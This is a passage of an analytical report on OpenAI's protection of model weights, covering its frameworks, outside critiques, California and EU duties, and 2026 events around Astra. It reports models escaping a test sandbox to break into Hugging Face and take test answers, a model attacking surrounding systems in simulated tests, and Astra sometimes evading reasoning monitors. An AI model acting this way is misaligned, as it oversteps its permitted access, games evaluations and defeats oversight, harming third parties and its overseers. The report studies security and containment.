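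One of its experiments shows why the two dangers need separate evidence. People without a biology background took quizzes on making two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT Agent. With the model, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for abrin, a plant poison, and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for anthrax. The study could reliably detect only a large effect, and found none. But the participants used a test version of the product's web interface, so the result is weak evidence of what a thief could do with a copy of the model stripped of its safeguards.

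In August OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version as High in biology too. The security section of the GPT-5 system card is almost identical to the one for ChatGPT Agent, with the product's name changed, and both closely follow a paragraph in the June announcement. OpenAI said the card's account of its safeguards was a public summary of an internal report, with details that might help attackers removed. The Safety Advisory Group used the full report to conclude that the safeguards were sufficient.

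METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, made a more pointed comment in the same card. It had examined GPT-5 for risks such as sabotage of research and thought them unlikely. But it noted that if it had found serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because theft and internal use can cause harm before release. It recommended assessing such risks before or during training, with a margin for further progress. OpenAI promised something close to this in 2023, and version 2 is vaguest on this point.

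OpenAI did not say in either security section that it met the High standard. Several of its claims match practices in C.3, including access control, monitoring and layered defences. OpenAI did not mention independent audits of its security or summarise their findings, although the standard requires both.

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI extended its precaution to hacking in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, saying it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. Its models' success rate in capture-the-flag challenges (practice hacking contests) had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI repeated its list of controls from the summer almost word for word, but presented them as a defence against misuse and did not mention model weights.

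The decision added little to OpenAI's formal duties to prevent theft, because a High rating in cybersecurity requires the same security standard as one in biology. But the theft of such a model would be more dangerous, since the thief could use it to attack other companies or OpenAI itself. GPT-5.4 Thinking was later the first general-purpose model to get OpenAI's High cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI had already used similar ones for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model.

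### AI Lab Watch's assessment

Zach Stein-Perlman read the ChatGPT Agent card soon after its release and, in AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, called its security section "one vacuous paragraph". He thought OpenAI probably believed that it met its High standard, but he found its wording ambiguous because the company referred to "associated safeguards" without saying whether these included security. He argued that even an explicit claim would have been "basically unfalsifiable from the outside" because the standard was so vague. He still judged OpenAI's work on the release as a whole to be similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than any other AI company's.

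He also doubted that ChatGPT Agent was the first High model. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had never explained why this did not amount to meaningful help for novices. Answering expert questions well does not prove that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. But if he was right, the security requirement applied three months earlier than OpenAI acknowledged.

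In August he set out the wider argument in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Until that summer, AI companies had mostly argued that their models were safe because they could do little harm. Once a company accepts that a model might help extremists build a biological weapon, safety depends on preventing misuse through the company's own service and on keeping extremists from getting the weights. He wrote that OpenAI had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence on misuse, but had said nothing substantive about theft and had not named the kinds of attacker it could withstand.

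He estimated that OpenAI's security was "slightly above SL2". On RAND's scale, that is enough to stop opportunistic professionals but not criminal syndicates or insiders. He called the estimate a guess and did not show how he reached it. It fits the public evidence reasonably well. OpenAI's insider-risk programme and information tenting are aimed at the syndicates and insiders that SL3 is meant to stop, but nothing OpenAI published shows that these measures would stop them.

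OpenAI's rivals had been more specific, though not always more convincing. AI Lab Watch compared their claims:

- Anthropic claimed to be highly protected against organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies, but its standard left out insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman objected that many outsiders could hack an insider.
- Google DeepMind claimed SL2, which he believed but considered too low.
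- xAI claimed that a motivated non-state attacker could not steal its critical model information, which he found "very implausible".

Stein-Perlman thought SL3 was the right level for the models of 2025. Without it, criminals might steal the weights and publish them, giving access to extremists who could not have stolen them themselves. He accepted that SL3 would leave a gap, since a state could still steal a model and then sell it or store it carelessly. Only SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states, would give real assurance. But he did not think even a safety-minded company should adopt SL5 unilaterally, partly because competition from less careful companies would pressure it to rush.

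He wanted SL5 for later models that greatly speed up AI research. If a rival can steal such a model immediately, its developer can't slow down for safety without risking its lead. Strong security would also make it harder to tamper with training, or for a misbehaving model to do damage inside the company. If SL5 proved too expensive, he wanted companies to be demonstrably more secure than their competitors, admit publicly that rushing had left security in a bad state, and try to coordinate so that all could improve.

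He wrote that OpenAI was not on course for this because it had defined no standard beyond its current security. He also wrote that Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect against states, but OpenAI had said in May 2024 that it would need to become resilient to sophisticated state attacks. His broader criticism still holds, because OpenAI did not write that aim into version 2.

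### Why OpenAI scored zero

Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), was harsher. The version dated 13 July 2025 gave OpenAI 0% for "Prep for extreme security", which counted for 12% of the total. Anthropic got 3% and Google DeepMind 5%, while Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek also got 0%. OpenAI's overall score was 17%, the third highest of the seven companies.

The scoring standard explains most of this. It required a company to be preparing to protect its weights and code from "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" by the time AI massively speeds up research, which amounts to SL5. The score therefore measures preparation for a future threat, and a company that could stop every criminal group in July 2025 could still have scored zero. The date also matters, because OpenAI released its first High model four days later.

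Stein-Perlman cautioned that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", that the scores and weights were largely judgment calls, and that some important variables are hard to measure. In September 2025 he announced that he was no longer maintaining the site, so the scorecard does not cover anything OpenAI did after that.

OpenAI's zero is compatible with the 66.7% that Wang and colleagues gave it for weight security. They scored what companies had disclosed about basic practices, whereas Stein-Perlman asked whether a company was preparing to withstand attacks by the world's best intelligence services. Both assessments relied on public information, so OpenAI could not get credit in either for defences it kept secret.

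OpenAI has a good reason to keep some of them secret, since a thief who knows which behaviour sets off an alarm can avoid it. Even disclosing its level of security could tell stronger attackers that they are likely to succeed. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind both took that risk, and secrecy is a weak reason for OpenAI not to say whether it meets a standard it has already published.

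## Legal duties and the first possible Critical model in 2026

OpenAI made its security promises of 2023 and 2025 voluntarily, but by 2026 California and EU law had made part of that work compulsory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It did not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

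### What OpenAI told regulators about its weights

OpenAI listed its protections under four headings:

- **Unreleased weights:** encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, logins that need more than one form of proof, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, and physical access controls and inspections at the sites that hold the hardware.
- **Access through software:** only authorised staff can reach the weights this way. OpenAI regularly reviews the access controls, limits the rate of access and monitors it.
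- **Insiders:** screening and training for employees and contractors, and monitoring for unusual activity. Models run in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that restrict outgoing traffic by default.
- **Checks:** internal and external assessments, including simulated attacks, SOC 2 audits and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

The rate limit is a useful addition to the protections OpenAI had described before. Weights are very large files, so a thief who can read them only slowly needs more time and is easier to notice. The wording is also firmer than in June 2024, when OpenAI wrote that its protections for weights "may include" the items on its list. But OpenAI still didn't say how many people have access, which attackers the controls should stop, or what the outside assessors found. It had promised public summaries of audit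 findings in 2025, but gave only a list of the audits it undergoes.

### What the laws made compulsory

The California act, as passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising less in its framework.

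European law is more demanding as written. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine developers that fall short. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories commit to defining which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Critics had said since 2023 that OpenAI's pledge lacked this detail. OpenAI described its document as the public summary of its framework under the Code. It doesn't name any attackers in the summary, though it may in the full version.

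OpenAI can therefore no longer choose whether to protect its weights or whether to publish an account of how it does so. It also has less freedom to change that account quietly, because it has committed to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. Its American operating company is responsible for compliance in California, and its Irish subsidiary for compliance in Europe. The Preparedness Framework's stricter promises, including the High security standard and the halt at Critical, probably remain voluntary, because OpenAI named the new document as its framework under the California act.

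Neither set of rules guarantees that the public would hear of a theft. California's act makes the exfiltration of weights reportable only if it results in death or injury. Under the European Code, developers are expected to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, but to the Commission's AI Office rather than the public. A breach like the one in early 2023, which involved no weights, could still stay private.

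### The July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed off and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack computers, so it had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters it uses with customers. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its production database.

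OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and that the models had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its side, and OpenAI's security team noticed it separately.

This was a failure of containment, which is different from the theft of weights. Containment means limiting what a model can reach while it runs, while securing its weights means stopping anyone from copying them. An employee could steal the weights of a model that has never left its sandbox. A model can also attack another company over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's computers, which seems to be what happened in July. OpenAI reported that the models took test answers and used other people's login details. It did not report that any person or model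 had taken weights, but it did not expressly rule this out.

The two problems overlap when a model might steal its own weights. Under the 2023 framework, a model counted as Critical if it could copy its own weights out past OpenAI's existing security. The July models had overcome one obstacle to this, the barrier between their test environment and the internet. They would also have had to reach the stored weights and send out an enormous file, and OpenAI described no attempt at either. OpenAI had dropped that definition in 2025, so its framework no longer required it to assess how close the models had come.

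OpenAI later acknowledged a gap in its monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had concentrated on the internal use of its best models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every training and testing run in which models could use tools. It also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. That is little reassurance about theft, because a thief would run the model without those safeguards, much as OpenAI had in the original test.

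OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and cut off researchers' access to it. It brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and elsewhere. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

### Astra and the promise to halt

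Within weeks, OpenAI faced the first test of its 2025 promise to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Astra played no part in the July incident.

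| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra may be Critical; Astra work that does not meet stricter security requirements is paused |
| 18 August | A two-week pause in some training has taken place; the largest planned run is on hold; some Astra training continues |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

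The two-week pause is weak evidence that OpenAI carried out the promised halt. It covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) linked the pause to the Hugging Face incident and said that it included "certain training for Astra". OpenAI gave no start or end date, so the pause may have been partly or wholly over before 7 August. The large run it held back for longer was meant for future versions of Astra.

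On 7 August, OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for all work on Astra, including stronger isolation from the internet and from other internal systems. On 18 August, it reported that some Astra training and testing met these requirements, but "a significant number" of workloads were still paused. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

The promise is better judged from 7 August, although OpenAI could argue that the clause did not yet apply, because it covers models that reach Critical and until 1 September OpenAI had found only that Astra might. That argument would be inconsistent with its own practice. It had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in 2025 without definitive evidence, and it told regulators that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)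 also reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

There is a better argument that OpenAI complied with the clause, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate controls and does not require it to publish them. If OpenAI's new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, it could let work that met them continue and stop the rest, as it says it did. This would also serve the clause's purpose, which is to prevent a dangerous model from being developed under inadequate protection.

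On a stricter reading, OpenAI broke the promise if any Astra training continued before the standard was complete. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that over the previous weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. It gave examples, but it didn't say when it had finished defining the requirements, and it didn't call them a Critical standard. OpenAI clearly slowed down, and it described the cost and delay to its research as great. Outsiders can't tell whether it halted as promised, because that depends on what its internal requirements contained on 7 August, which they can't see.

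OpenAI's framework also has a looser rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks while a Critical model is in development. The company has a stronger case that it met this rule, since it paused work that fell short. But the company itself decides what counts as sufficient.

### How OpenAI protected Astra's weights

A pause in training does not protect weights that already exist. During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and a thief could steal any of them during the pause. How the developer stores and handles these copies therefore matters more to the security pledge than how long the pause lasts.

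OpenAI did announce such measures. The list of 7 August includes "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "increased security for Astra checkpoints, using encryption and enhanced access controls". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists checkpoint encryption among the steps the company took to secure its internal work on Astra.

It is unclear how much this added, because OpenAI had told regulators in May that it already encrypted unreleased weights in storage and in transit. In August it may have added another layer, or extended encryption to research copies that had lacked it. Encryption protects weights only from people who can't get the keys, and a conventional system has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. In 2024 OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach an authorised chip, but it did not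 say whether it did this for Astra.

OpenAI also gave theft little attention in its account of the dangers. It named two ways Astra could contribute to severe harm: malicious people might use it, or the model might take harmful actions on its own. A thief would belong to the first group, but the filters, account restrictions and monitoring that OpenAI described for that group would not affect a stolen copy. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures do not indicate how often a stolen copy would refuse such requests after someone retrained it.

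Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to give only a small group of testers early access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. This restriction also makes the weights more attractive to steal, because theft is a way around it.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published later by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network that was built without any deliberate route in and whose design had been through a security review. Both Astra models solved this challenge, the institute's hardest to date, with their cyber safeguards off. A thief with the weights could run the model in roughly the same state, without those safeguards. The result also suggests that attackers with such a model could attempt break-ins that once needed a much more skilled team, including break-ins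 at AI companies, so security that stopped a criminal group in 2024 may not stop the same group now.

Astra might also help to steal its own weights, although the evidence is mixed. OpenAI built a simulated test modelled on the July incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI cautioned that passing such tests does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI relies on those monitors to catch unauthorised access and data theft, and they would be less dependable against a model that was trying to take its own weights.

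### The position in December 2026

OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an admission that the framework was outdated and a plan to rewrite all of it. OpenAI's wording was milder. It wanted a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

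OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework or a Critical security standard by early December. The gap it left in 2025 had become more serious by then because it had released several Critical models. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that is High in AI self-improvement.

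The self-improvement rating makes theft by a rival developer more worrying, because a model that is good at AI research could help the thief build a better one. Stein-Perlman wanted SL5 for models that greatly speed up such research, although a High rating alone does not show that a model does this. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" and had strengthened its internal security against both human misuse and misaligned models. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting the rating "rather than dodging". He thought its extra monitoring and alignment checks were "not nothing", but did not expect them to be enough when it mattered most.

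OpenAI's most detailed security work that autumn was on containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, described moving training and testing into offline environments and using its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The attacking models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings, since it had announced simulated attacks in 2024 and 2025 without giving any results.

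OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Offline training should make it harder for a model or a remote hacker to get weights out, but it does much less to stop an employee with permission to handle the files.

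On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work on site under a pilot scheme to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These assessors could see internal evidence that the public cannot, but OpenAI did not list the protection of weights among their main subjects.
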